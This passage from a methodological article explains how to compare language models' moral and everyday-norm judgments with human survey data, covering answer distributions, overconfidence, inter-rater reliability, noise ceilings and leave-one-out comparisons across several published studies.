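| GPT models | 0.25 | about 0.34 |
| Mix of ten models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |
| Always the majority's verdict (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "50 percent acceptable" every time (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A second group of 32 people (calculated) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The GPT models' overall average is no better than that of a program that answers "50 percent" to every dilemma, or one that always assigns 100 percent to the majority verdict. The breakdown by level of agreement shows that the models resemble the second program, since they do well where people agree and badly where people split. The overall average doesn't show this, so a study of distributions should report both the average and the breakdown.

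Russo and colleagues also tried steering the models by telling them to judge by sets of moral values, drawn from the reasons people had given when judging dilemmas on similar topics. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, about the noise floor. On the dilemmas with the least agreement, it fell from 0.31 to 0.05, but answering "50 percent" to each of those would score about as well.

Reddit commenters choose which posts to judge and can read each other's replies, so they are not a random sample and their judgments are not fully independent. The real noise floor may therefore be higher than the formula gives. The commenters judged the original posts, while the models read shorter versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to make them harder to recognize from training data. If a rewrite left out a detail that had divided the commenters, part of the gap between commenters and models comes from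 the rewriting. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

Evaluators can compare the reasons given for verdicts in the same way. The ten values that models cited most often made up 81.6 percent of all the values they cited, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common values. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that the models with the highest agreement with majority labels gave a different mix of moral grounds than people did. A matching verdict is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs the same considerations as people.

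### Good labels and overconfident shares

More recent models can also choose the right label but be far too sure of it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader when that is the only way to save the hostages. In November 2025, they queried the models that run online. Most of the study concerns how answers change when the victims are relatives or their suffering is vivid, but it also compares the models' answers to the original dilemmas with people's answers.

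Each participant saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people judged the original version. Each model answered that version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three wordings and two option orders. Sauter and Schirmer labelled people's and models' shares as for, against or ambiguous, the three classes that *MoCa* used. They also computed the cross-entropy and the average gap between people's and models' shares.

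| Model | Same class as people | Average gap | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.273 | 2.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.240 | 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.313 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.412 | 3.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 45% | 0.261 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30% | 0.252 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o-mini had the best labels of all 22 models but one of the higher cross-entropies. When it disagreed with people, it was often nearly certain. People's shares were between 30 and 70 percent on 60 percent of the dilemmas, while the GPT and Claude 4.5 models had shares in that range on at most 20 percent. With 20 dilemmas, the difference between 65 and 60 percent agreement is one dilemma, but the gaps are all well above the noise floor of about 0.09.

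Llama-2-7B-Chat has the lowest cross-entropy but ties with Llama-3-8B-Instruct for last place on labels, which makes it a poor candidate for the most human-like model. Assuming natural logarithms, a program that always answered "50 percent" would score 0.69, better than every model in the study. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the low cross-entropy of some small models to random wavering, but their procedure could also produce it. A model that always picks the first option will seem evenly split once both orders count equally. The researchers also recorded 50 percent for any wording of a dilemma to which a model gave no valid answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the other models, so some of its apparent hesitation may be refusal.

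Models show the same overconfidence when people ask them for advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions. They asked ten people about each scenario and sampled 20 answers from each of 25 models. Where people split evenly, a model's most common recommendation made up more than 91 percent of its answers on average. The researchers instructed models to commit to one action in each answer, but a model could still vary its choice across answers. For many models, the share of answers recommending an action differed from the share of people choosing it by close to 0.5, the largest possible gap when people are evenly split. Two panels of ten people drawn from an evenly split population would differ by about 0.18 on average.

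Models also sometimes failed to match the spread of human answers when most people agreed. Even some leading models recommended the less popular action in 15 to 20 percent of the scenarios where at least 80 percent of people agreed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 told a manager who feared layoffs to admit the fear to a worried team, while 90 percent of people would have hidden it.

### Home robots and the number of answers

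When there are many possible answers, researchers can also count how many different ones appear. Xu and colleagues did this for companion robots, with 210 scenarios, 18 possible behaviors, 100 people and seven models. For each scenario, people gave between 11 and 28 valid first choices, and each model gave up to 16, one for each personality description.

These counts aren't directly comparable, because a larger group tends to include more of the rare answers. Suppose the shares of six actions in a population are 50, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent. A group of 11 people from this population will choose about 4.1 different actions on average, and a group of 28 about 5.4. A model sampled fewer times than there are people on the panel would therefore tend to look less varied than people, even if it had exactly the same distribution.

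Xu and colleagues therefore reduced every group to the size of the smallest one for that scenario, between 11 and 16 answers. Drawing one random subset would add more chance variation, so they calculated the average over all possible subsets. If $n_k$ of $n$ people chose action $k$, the expected number of different actions in a subset of $m$ is

$$\sum_k \left[1 - \binom{n-n_k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}\right]$$

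where the fraction is the chance that the subset contains nobody who chose action $k$.

Before the researchers matched the number of human and model answers, people made 4.96 different choices per scenario and the models made 2.07 to 3.50. After matching, people made 4.68 and the models made 2.06 to 3.46. Unequal numbers of answers therefore explain only a small part of the difference. They would have mattered more if the researchers had compared 100 people with ten model answers.

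Models look closer to people when the same study compares overall shares. Xu and colleagues grouped the behaviors into seven categories, averaged each category's share over all scenarios, and found total variations from people of only 0.086 to 0.172. Averaging over scenarios before measuring the distance can hide large errors. Suppose people split evenly between comforting someone and keeping quiet in each of two scenarios. A model that always comforts in one and always keeps quiet in the other has a total variation of zero overall, but 0.5 in each scenario.

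A model can reproduce too little of people's variety and still pick actions that most of them accept. Xu and colleagues chose one action per scenario by a vote among 16 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. The winning action was a person's first choice in 41.0 percent of cases, compared with 10.3 percent for a random choice. Because people disagreed, no fixed choice per scenario could have scored above 49.1 percent. People had explicitly marked the winning action as inappropriate in 11.7 percent of cases, compared with 37.3 percent for a random choice.

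### Repeated answers and different people

A distance between distributions treats 40 answers from one model like answers from 40 people. But human answers vary mostly because people differ, whereas the model's answers vary because of random word choice, changes in the prompt, or both. A person who gave the same verdict 40 times would seem consistent, and nobody would fault them for not representing the population.

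Researchers can also adjust the spread of a model's answers directly by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. When Russo and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's average gap fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Jo adjusted the temperature of a small Llama model to fit people's survey answers and cut its average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Neither change added any knowledge about people to the model. Temperature also cannot change which answer has the highest probability, so when Jo used people's real answers to choose the best temperature for each question, a distance of 0.11 remained.

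Matching the distribution of answers to each item does not produce plausible individuals. A strict person is strict about many behaviors, but a model's 40 separate answers to one item have no connection with its 40 answers to the next. A model that matches every item could still be useless for questions about individuals, such as how many people would object to at least one of a robot's habits.

Using several models helps only a little in reproducing the spread of human answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, to match their ten human raters, and the most common recommendation made up at least 83 percent of the models' answers even where people were divided. Finding out whether a model can take one person's place in a mixed group of raters requires a different test.

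The human distribution reflects noise as well as opinion. Careless answers mostly cancel out in a mean, but they remain in the distribution and make it wider. Some of the 4.68 different choices in the companion-robot study probably reflect individual people's inconsistency, since first choices often changed when a scenario was repeated. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would reproduce this noise too.

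### When the spread is the right target

The full spread of answers is the right target when a model is meant to represent a population. A designer might use a model to estimate how many residents of a care home would object to a robot that enters without knocking, and a researcher might use one to try out a survey. In both cases, a model that reports only the prevailing view gives a wrong answer, even if it identifies that view correctly. For these uses, it is usually best to score the percentages the model states, because its own answers don't need to vary the way people's do.

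A robot that has to choose one action, however, does worse if it matches the distribution. On the 60 percent item, a robot would match the distribution exactly by randomly treating the action as acceptable 60 percent of the time. It would then agree with a randomly chosen person 52 percent of the time, while a robot that always treated the action as acceptable would agree 60 percent of the time. On the numeric items, drawing one answer from people's distribution would make the model as inaccurate as a typical person, with an error of 1.60 against the true means instead of 0.80. Random choice would also make the robot's behavior unpredictable.

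Taubenfeld and colleagues likewise treat the comparison with people's spread of answers as a diagnosis, and do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population's views. They worry that a model that always takes the same side of an open question pushes millions of users in one direction. Random variation would be an odd remedy, since each user would still get only one side. Russo and colleagues point out that users often see only one reply, and they suggest replies that set out several moral views.

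A robot can still use the spread of answers without imitating it. If it predicts that 40 percent of people would object to an action, it can ask first or look for an alternative that fewer people reject. A researcher can test this by asking the model, for each item, what share of people would object and what the robot should do. The researcher should score the first answer against the distribution of human responses, and the second by how many people accept or reject the chosen action.

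## Inter-rater reliability and the highest attainable score

The spread of people's answers matters even when a model only has to match their average. A panel mean comes from a limited number of people, so it depends partly on chance, which no model can predict. To find out how high a model could score, researchers can use measures of inter-rater reliability to estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the items and how much from the people who happened to answer.

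### Two ways to calculate reliability

The intraclass correlation is a ratio of variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For norm ratings, the variance of interest is that of the items' true means, $\sigma_\mu^2$, and the unwanted part is the variance of people's deviations, $\sigma_e^2$:

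$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Both variances are 4 in the constructed example, so the intraclass correlation is 0.50. This is also the expected correlation between the ratings of two randomly chosen people.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average disagreement between two answers to the same item. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average disagreement between two answers drawn from anywhere in the table. For numeric ratings, disagreement is the squared difference. In the constructed example, it averages 8 for two people rating the same item and 16 for two answers drawn at random, so alpha is also 0.50. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that alpha with squared differences is the intraclass correlation when each answer is an item's mean plus an independent,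 bell-shaped deviation.

Alpha also works for choices, where disagreement is 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match. It allows for missing answers, which most norm surveys have. Hughes found that using absolute differences in alpha makes the estimate much too low, though a researcher who scores models by mean absolute error might be inclined to use them.

### What the coefficients treat as error

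Both coefficients count any difference between people's answers to the same item as error, whether it comes from opinion, misreading, carelessness or strictness. An extended version of the intraclass correlation can separate out strictness. Its "absolute agreement" form counts strictness as error, and its "consistency" form ignores it. If strictness accounted for a quarter of people's variance in the constructed example, absolute agreement would still be 0.50, but consistency would be 4/(4+3), or 0.57. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both forms and reporting both if they differ. Alpha offers no such choice because, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out, it does not distinguish systematic bias from random error.

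The appropriate version depends on whether the same people rated every item. If they did, a strict rater lowers all the panel means equally, which doesn't affect a correlation, so consistency is the relevant figure. If each item has its own mix of raters, as in the survey behind the church ratings, some panels will happen to contain more strict raters than others. These differences in strictness add noise to the comparison between items and should count as error.

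Neither version separates differences of opinion from careless rating. A rater may be relaxed about phone calls on the bus but unusually bothered by eating there. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction between rater and item, and Liljequist and colleagues include it in the "noise" along with measurement error. That may be reasonable for blood pressure readings, but many of people's real differences of opinion about norms are part of this interaction.

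Careful raters can produce a low reliability coefficient. Suppose a survey covers a hundred behaviors and 60 percent of people sincerely accept each one. Two people disagree about the same behavior 48 percent of the time, and two answers drawn at random from the whole survey differ equally often, so alpha is zero. Alpha would still be zero if 95 percent of people accepted each behavior, even though two people would then agree 90.5 percent of the time. Alpha and the intraclass correlation measure how well people's answers distinguish one item from another, not how often people agree.

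For the same reason, reliability depends on the choice of items. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* warns that pooling very diverse cases inflates the intraclass correlation. If people disagreed as much as before in the constructed example, adding outrageous and entirely innocent behaviors until the variance of the true means rose from 4 to 9 would raise the correlation from 0.50 to 0.69. Using only borderline behaviors, with a variance of 1, would lower it to 0.20.

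A single item can also change alpha considerably in a small data set. Hughes analyzes 12 items that four people sorted into five categories, with some answers missing. They agreed completely or almost completely on every item but one, for which they gave four different answers. Alpha is 0.74 with that item and 0.86 without it. With so few items, the 95 percent confidence interval for alpha on the full set runs from 0.46 to 1.00.

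Fixed thresholds are a poor guide to whether norm data are usable. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) cites a common rule that alpha should be at least 0.667 to draw conclusions from the data. Alpha in the constructed example is below that threshold, yet the means of its panels of 40 are very close to the true means.

### The reliability of an average

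Averaging over $k$ people leaves the variance of the true means unchanged and divides the variance of the deviations by $k$. The reliability of the average, or panel reliability, follows from the one-rater reliability by the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

In the constructed example, reliability is 0.50 for one rater, 0.83 for the mean of 5 and 0.976 for the mean of 40.

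A common mistake is to score a model against panel means but report the reliability of a single rater. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, show how much these reliabilities can differ, using a well-known test of word similarity. Thirteen people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs, and later researchers used only the mean ratings. Reliability was 0.59 for a single rating but 0.95 for the mean of 13.

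To check the theory, Wong and Paritosh collected 13 new ratings of every pair, twice. The reliability between the two collections was 0.574 for individual ratings and 0.940 for means. The Spearman-Brown formula predicted well how much extra raters would improve reliability, even from only two ratings per pair. The formula applies to means of numeric ratings, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. Researchers can estimate the reliability of majority votes by collecting the votes again or by repeatedly resampling the existing answers.

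If a paper makes this mistake and reports a reliability of 0.50 for the constructed example, readers may dismiss good panel means as unreliable, or they may take 0.50 as the human ceiling and conclude that a model with a correlation of 0.88 has exceeded it.

Reporting only the panel reliability would hide how much individual raters disagree. If the one-rater reliability were just 0.10, the mean of 40 people would still have a reliability of 0.82. The mean would come out much the same with 40 other people, but the high reliability could easily be mistaken for a sign of consensus. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the one-rater reliability, which describes the rating process, and the panel reliability, which describes the averages that researchers use.

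### How noise limits a correlation

Imagine a perfect predictor that gives the true mean $\mu_i$ for every item. Its correlation with the observed panel means $\bar y_i$ is still below 1, because those means contain chance deviations. The deviations are independent of the true means, so the only variance that the predictor and the panel share is $\sigma_\mu^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

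$$\text{corr}(\mu,\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu\sqrt{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_e^2/k}} = \sqrt{\rho_k}$$

The limit is the square root of the panel reliability, not the reliability itself. For an imperfect model whose errors are independent of the raters' deviations, noise reduces the correlation by the same factor:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

The constructed model has a correlation of 0.89 with the true means. What a study would report depends on how many people it asked.

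| Raters per item | Panel reliability | Perfect predictor's correlation | Constructed model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The model is the same in every row. A reader who compared a study using 40 raters per item with a study using one rater per item might still think the studies had tested very different models.

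Noise also raises the mean absolute error. A perfect predictor would miss the panel mean by an average of 0.25 points with 40 raters and 0.71 points with five. The constructed model's error would rise from 0.80 against the true means to 0.84 with 40 raters and 1.07 with five.

### Correcting for the noise

Rearranging the last formula gives the correction for attenuation, which estimates the correlation a model would have with the true means:

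$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_k}}$$

For the constructed model, 0.88/0.988, 0.82/0.91 and 0.63/0.71 all give 0.89, apart from rounding. Some versions of the correction also divide by the square root of the model's reliability. That would be wrong if the aim is to score the answers a model actually gives, because random variation in those answers is one of the model's faults.

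The correction assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' deviations. Lam and Stork proposed a similar adjustment for labels with a correct answer. Resnick and colleagues consider its assumption unsafe, because one cannot tell from human labels alone whether a model's errors coincide with people's.

The assumption is easier to defend when the target is the population's average opinion. If the raters are a random sample of the population, any difference between their average and the population's is pure sampling error, which a model cannot share unless it has seen their ratings. However, raters from one online platform may differ from the wider community in consistent ways, and a model that has learned from similar people's writing may differ in the same ways. The correction cannot detect this, so it estimates the model's correlation with the opinions of people like the raters.

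A corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. This can happen by chance. If the observed correlation is 0.90 and the estimated reliability happens to be 0.75, the corrected value is 1.04. A model that had memorized the published means of panels of five would also reproduce the panels' sampling errors, so its observed correlation would be 1 and its corrected correlation 1.10. Using the wrong reliability has an even larger effect. Dividing the constructed model's 0.88 by the square root of the one-rater reliability gives 1.25.

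A corrected correlation above 1 is clearly wrong, but the same mistakes can also turn a mediocre correlation into a good one that looks plausible. A study that reports a corrected correlation should therefore also report the uncorrected correlation, the reliability and the number of raters used to estimate it.

### Four figures that papers call a ceiling

Researchers use "ceiling" for at least four different quantities, only one of which is the highest score a model could be expected to achieve against a panel mean. The table shows all four for the constructed example.

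| Comparison | Expected correlation | 5 raters | 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with another person | $\rho_1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One person with the mean of the rest | $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_{k-1}}$ | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| One panel with another of the same size | $\rho_k$ | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| A perfect predictor with a panel | $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| *The constructed model with a panel* | $0.89\sqrt{\rho_k}$ | 0.82 | 0.88 |

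With 40 raters, the model scores far above both figures for individual people but clearly below the figures for a second panel and a perfect predictor. With five raters, it scores almost as well as a second panel. A paper could truthfully report any of these comparisons, and each would give readers a different impression of the model.

A model can beat individual people and still fall far short of a perfect predictor. In the image-grading study described earlier, the model's correlation of 0.698 exceeded the "human ceiling" set by single annotators. If the annotators' grades behaved like the ratings in the constructed example, their agreement would imply a one-rater reliability of about 0.5, and a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.90 with the mean of all four annotators' grades. The model was compared with a larger panel than the single annotators were, but this difference would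 explain only about 0.02 of its lead.

A model can score higher than the correlation between two human panels, because both panels contain noise and a perfect predictor contains none. In the study of civil-service tasks, the two groups of experts correlated at 0.89. A perfect predictor would have reached roughly 0.94, the square root of that correlation. The ensemble of models reached 0.87, which is 0.02 below the human group and about 0.07 below the limit.

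### Upper and lower bounds from neuroscience

The true means are unknown in real data, so researchers must estimate the score a perfect predictor would get. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues introduced a way to do this for models of brain activity in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014). They measure how differently each person's brain responds to the two stimuli in every pair, such as pictures of a face and a house, and calculate the corresponding differences inside a model. The model's score is its correlation with one person's set of differences, averaged over people. The noise ceiling is the score the true model would get, given the noise in the data.

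For the upper bound, Nili and colleagues standardize each person's data to the same mean and spread, average the standardized data across people, and correlate this average with each person's data. No predictor can have a higher average correlation with the data from these particular people. The bound is higher than the true model's expected score because the average includes each person's own noise.

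The lower bound comes from comparing each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. This removes the unfair advantage of including a person's own ratings in the average, but the average is still a noisy estimate, so it does somewhat worse than the true model would.

Applied to ratings, the method gives these values in the constructed example.

| | 5 raters | 40 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.63 | 0.70 |
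| Perfect predictor | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Upper bound | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Constructed model | 0.63 | 0.63 |

More raters narrow the gap between the bounds without changing what a perfect predictor or the model would score. With five raters, the constructed model just reaches the lower bound, and a study might report that it explains everything the data allow. With 40 raters, the same model is clearly below the range. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the correct conclusion for the five-rater result, which is that the data cannot rule out the model and more data would be needed to reveal its remaining shortcomings.

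These bounds apply only to correlations with one person at a time. The constructed model's correlation with the panel mean is 0.88, so plotting it against the range of 0.70 to 0.72 would put the model far above the "ceiling". *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* avoids this problem by using the lower bound as its noise ceiling and plotting it beside the models' uncorrected correlations with individual participants' data.

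### People's agreement with themselves

For any given question, a perfect predictor of the true means predicts the same rating for everyone. A system with information about a particular person's views could predict that person's ratings better, but not perfectly, because people also change their own answers. Researchers can measure how much those answers change by asking the same person the same question twice.

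Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should do it, and answered again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, ranging from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. Forty-nine percent of the ratings changed, and 14 percent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other.

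Questions about everyday norms, such as reading in church, may produce steadier answers than sacrificial dilemmas, which are harder. But the result of 0.66 is similar to those for other moral questionnaires. An earlier study of yes-or-no dilemmas also found 0.66, and two studies of agreement with general moral statements found correlations from 0.46 to 0.82.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated answers across people within each dilemma, so the 0.66 estimates how much of people's disagreement about an item is stable. If people's deviations in the constructed example were equally stable, 2.64 of their variance of 4 would be lasting personal differences and 1.36 would be temporary fluctuation. About two thirds of what the intraclass correlation treats as error would then be something a person would repeat a week later, such as an opinion, a habit of strictness or a consistent misreading.

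The ceiling is higher for a system that adapts to individuals. Across items, a person's second set of answers would correlate at (4+2.64)/8, or 0.83, with the first. A predictor based on all of a person's stable views would reach the square root of that, 0.91, against a single set of answers, while one based only on the population's means would reach 0.71. A ceiling is therefore meaningful only for a particular kind of predictor.

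In Xu and colleagues' study, participants repeated their first choice in 43 of 99 cases. The researchers use this figure to check data quality, not as a ceiling on scores. On average, 51.5 percent of people chose the most popular action in a scenario, and the researchers don't treat that figure as a ceiling either. It measures how much people disagreed, and a robot with information about its owner might predict that owner's choices more often.

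### The best score on disputed labels

The square-root formula applies to correlations with means. For categorical verdicts, *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) estimates the highest attainable score by simulation. Its data include about 32,000 stories from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues later used, with a median of eight judgments per story. Commenters decided whether the author, someone else, everyone or nobody was in the wrong, or asked for more information. A second data set has 10,000 pairs of short descriptions of actions, for which paid raters chose the less ethical action.

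The researchers imagine an oracle that knows what share of the community would give each verdict on a story but does not know which people happened to comment. Because the actual shares are unknown, the researchers first use all the stories to estimate how evenly opinion usually splits, then combine this with the verdicts on each story to get a range of plausible shares. If a story has only three verdicts and all three blame the author, for example, they don't assume that the whole community would. They then draw shares at random from each story's range, treat them as the oracle's prediction, and score them against the collected verdicts. They repeat this thousands of times and average the scores to estimate the highest attainable score.

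The reported score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each verdict, it combines how often the model is correct when it gives that verdict with the share of that verdict's true cases that the model finds. It then averages the results across verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| Predictor | Stories, macro F1 | Pairs of actions, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 0.305 | 0.783 |
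| Human performance | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated oracle | 0.707 | 0.846 |

The models date from 2020, so their results don't show how current systems perform, but the difference between people and the oracle is still instructive. On the stories, a model that scored 0.60 would comfortably beat the human figure but still fall well short of the estimated limit. On the pairs of actions, people are already close to that limit. Lourie and colleagues call human performance a misleadingly low target on ambiguous tasks.

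A predictor could achieve a higher F1 score than the oracle. The oracle always gives the most likely verdict, and Lourie and colleagues note that this is not the best strategy for every measure. For example, a predictor can sometimes raise its macro F1 by choosing rare verdicts more often. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it is a proper scoring rule. On the stories, the estimated oracle had a cross-entropy of 0.742, compared with 1.030 for the best model and 1.609 for giving every verdict equal probability. There is no human cross-entropy score because it is hard to get people to state a whole distribution.

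In simulations, the estimates were within about 3 percent of the oracle's real score, even with only three judgments per item. The method assumes that judgments are independent, as they were in the simulations, but those of Reddit commenters are not fully independent, even though Lourie and colleagues kept only direct replies to each post. If some commenters go along with the majority, verdicts will be more unanimous than the community's private opinions, and the estimated best score will probably be too high for a model that predicts those opinions.

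## Comparing the model with one held-out person

A ceiling shows how much a model could still improve. A robot designer may have the more practical question of whether the model gives a better idea of a community's norms than one of its members would. Researchers can test this with a leave-one-out comparison, in which they hold out each rater in turn and score both that rater and the model against the other raters' answers.

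### The procedure step by step

1. Choose one rater and set that person's answers aside.
2. For every item the person rated, average the answers of the other raters.
3. Calculate the person's mean absolute error against these averages.
4. Calculate the model's mean absolute error against the same averages, on the same items.
5. Put the person's answers back and repeat the steps for every other rater.
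6. Report the share of raters whose error is larger than the model's.

If $k$ people rated item $i$, the target when rater $j$ is held out is

$$\bar y_{i,-j} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{l\neq j} y_{il}$$

Suppose five people rate an item 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the model answers 5. With the first person held out, the target is 7, so the person misses by 5 points and the model by 2. With the second person held out, the target is 6, so the person is exactly right and the model misses by 1. A single item is therefore weak evidence of anyone's accuracy, so the procedure averages each person's misses over all the items they rated.

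The model and the held-out person should be scored on the same items because people agree much more on some items than on others. A rater who happened to get many items on which everyone agrees would have a small error without being a better judge of norms.

Researchers can also use a correlation. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) correlated each person's ratings with the average ratings of other people in the same society. They included only people who had rated at least 30 items.

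### Why the person's own answer must come out

A simpler procedure would compare everyone with the mean of the full panel. But each person's answer is part of that mean and pulls the mean toward itself. The effect has an exact size:

$$y_{ij}-\bar y_i = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\big(y_{ij}-\bar y_{i,-j}\big)$$

Including a person's own answer in the mean shrinks their miss by a fraction $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of raters. That is 20 percent with five raters and 2.5 percent with 40. In the example above, the first person would miss the full panel's mean by 4 points instead of 5. The model's miss doesn't shrink in this way, because its answer isn't in the mean.

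In the constructed example, people's deviations have a variance of 4. A person's expected squared error is $4(1-1/k)$ if the mean includes their own answer and $4(1+1/(k-1))$ if it does not. The second is above 4 because the mean of the other raters also varies by chance.

| Target | Person, 5 raters | Model, 5 raters | Person, 40 raters | Model, 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel for both | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
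| Remaining raters for both | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Remaining raters for the person, full panel for the model | 5.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

The person's squared error against the true means would be 4 and the model's 1, a difference of 3. The leave-one-out comparison gives this difference for a panel of any size, because the noise in the target adds the same amount to both errors. With the full panel as the target, the difference is 1.4 with five raters and 2.8 with 40. Under that target, a model exactly as accurate as a typical person would look worse than the person, with a squared error of 4.8 against 3.2 when there are five raters.

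Eriksson and colleagues compared the model with individuals in each of 90 societies (last row of the table). They scored each person against the other respondents and the model against all respondents. This gives the model a slight advantage when panels are small, but their panels had a median of 54 ratings, so the difference is negligible in most cases.

A person's own vote can matter more when the target is a majority answer, because one vote may decide it. On the 60 percent item of the constructed example, a member of a five-person panel agrees with the panel's majority 70 percent of the time, while a new person does so 54 percent of the time. With 23 raters, the figures are 62 and 57 percent.

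In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had panels of about that size judge statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They compared 35 language models with 2,046 Americans, using the majority of all human votes as the target. They acknowledge that this target may give people an advantage, and report that their results held under an alternative calculation designed to address it.

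### GPT-4.5 against 555 Americans

Strimling and colleagues made the best-known comparison between models and individuals on everyday norms. Their human data are the American ratings described earlier, in which 555 people each rated 50 of 555 items. That would average 50 ratings per item, but the researchers report about 40 without explaining the difference. They aimed for a sample balanced by gender, age, education and political views.

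The researchers queried GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models in August. The prompt asked each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a behavior and to estimate their average rating, using up to two decimal places.

The table gives $R^2$, the squared correlation with the average human ratings, and the mean absolute error on the scale from 0 to 9. Because people could answer only in whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the models' estimates and scored them again.

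| Model | $R^2$ | Error | People beaten | Error, rounded | People beaten, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.5's unrounded result, 100 percent, followed by the rounded results of the other three models, so GPT-4.5's lead looks larger than it is. With rounding, two of the 555 people did better than GPT-4.5.

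The comparison is fairer with rounding, because someone who knew the average was 6.43 could not have given a closer answer than 6. But rounding raises the models' errors by less than a tenth of a point and changes the shares only slightly.

The constructed model has an error of 0.84 against panels of 40, which is within the range of these four models. But almost nobody in the constructed example would score better than Claude Sonnet 4, whereas 2 percent of the real participants did. This is probably because real people differ in how typical their views are, while everyone in the example deviates from the average equally.

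The table compares each person's error on 50 items with the model's error on all 555. The researchers also compared people and models on identical items and found nearly the same result, so easier items do not explain the models' success.

It is less clear whether they left each person's own rating out of the average. They measure error from "the group average" and never mention removing anyone, which suggests that each person's rating stayed in. If so, people's errors are about 2.5 percent too small, and an error of 1.60 should be 1.64. Correcting this would make people look less accurate, so it could hardly reduce any of the published shares. In a study with five raters per item, keeping each person's own rating in the average could reverse the result.

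### Higher correlation, larger error

GPT-5 has the highest correlation in the table but a larger error than GPT-4.5. Strimling and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is better at predicting how the norms relate to one another, while GPT-4.5 is better at placing them on the scale.

A model that exaggerates, rating acceptable behaviors too high and unacceptable ones too low, would produce this pattern, because stretching the scale evenly leaves a correlation unchanged. Eriksson and colleagues found such exaggeration in GPT-5 when they asked it about 150 other scenarios. Its ratings for a society varied 1.58 times as much as the survey averages did. The newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro exaggerated too, by factors of 1.33 to 1.51. Eriksson and colleagues did not test GPT-4.5, so exaggeration is only a plausible explanation for the difference between the two models.

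Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, such as 2.35, 6.75 and 7.85, which limits how finely the model can distinguish norms.

### The largest misses

A model with a small average error can still make very large errors on particular items. The table lists some of GPT-4.5's worst estimates and the other models' errors on the same items. A minus sign means the model rated the behavior as less appropriate than people did.

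| Item | Average human rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
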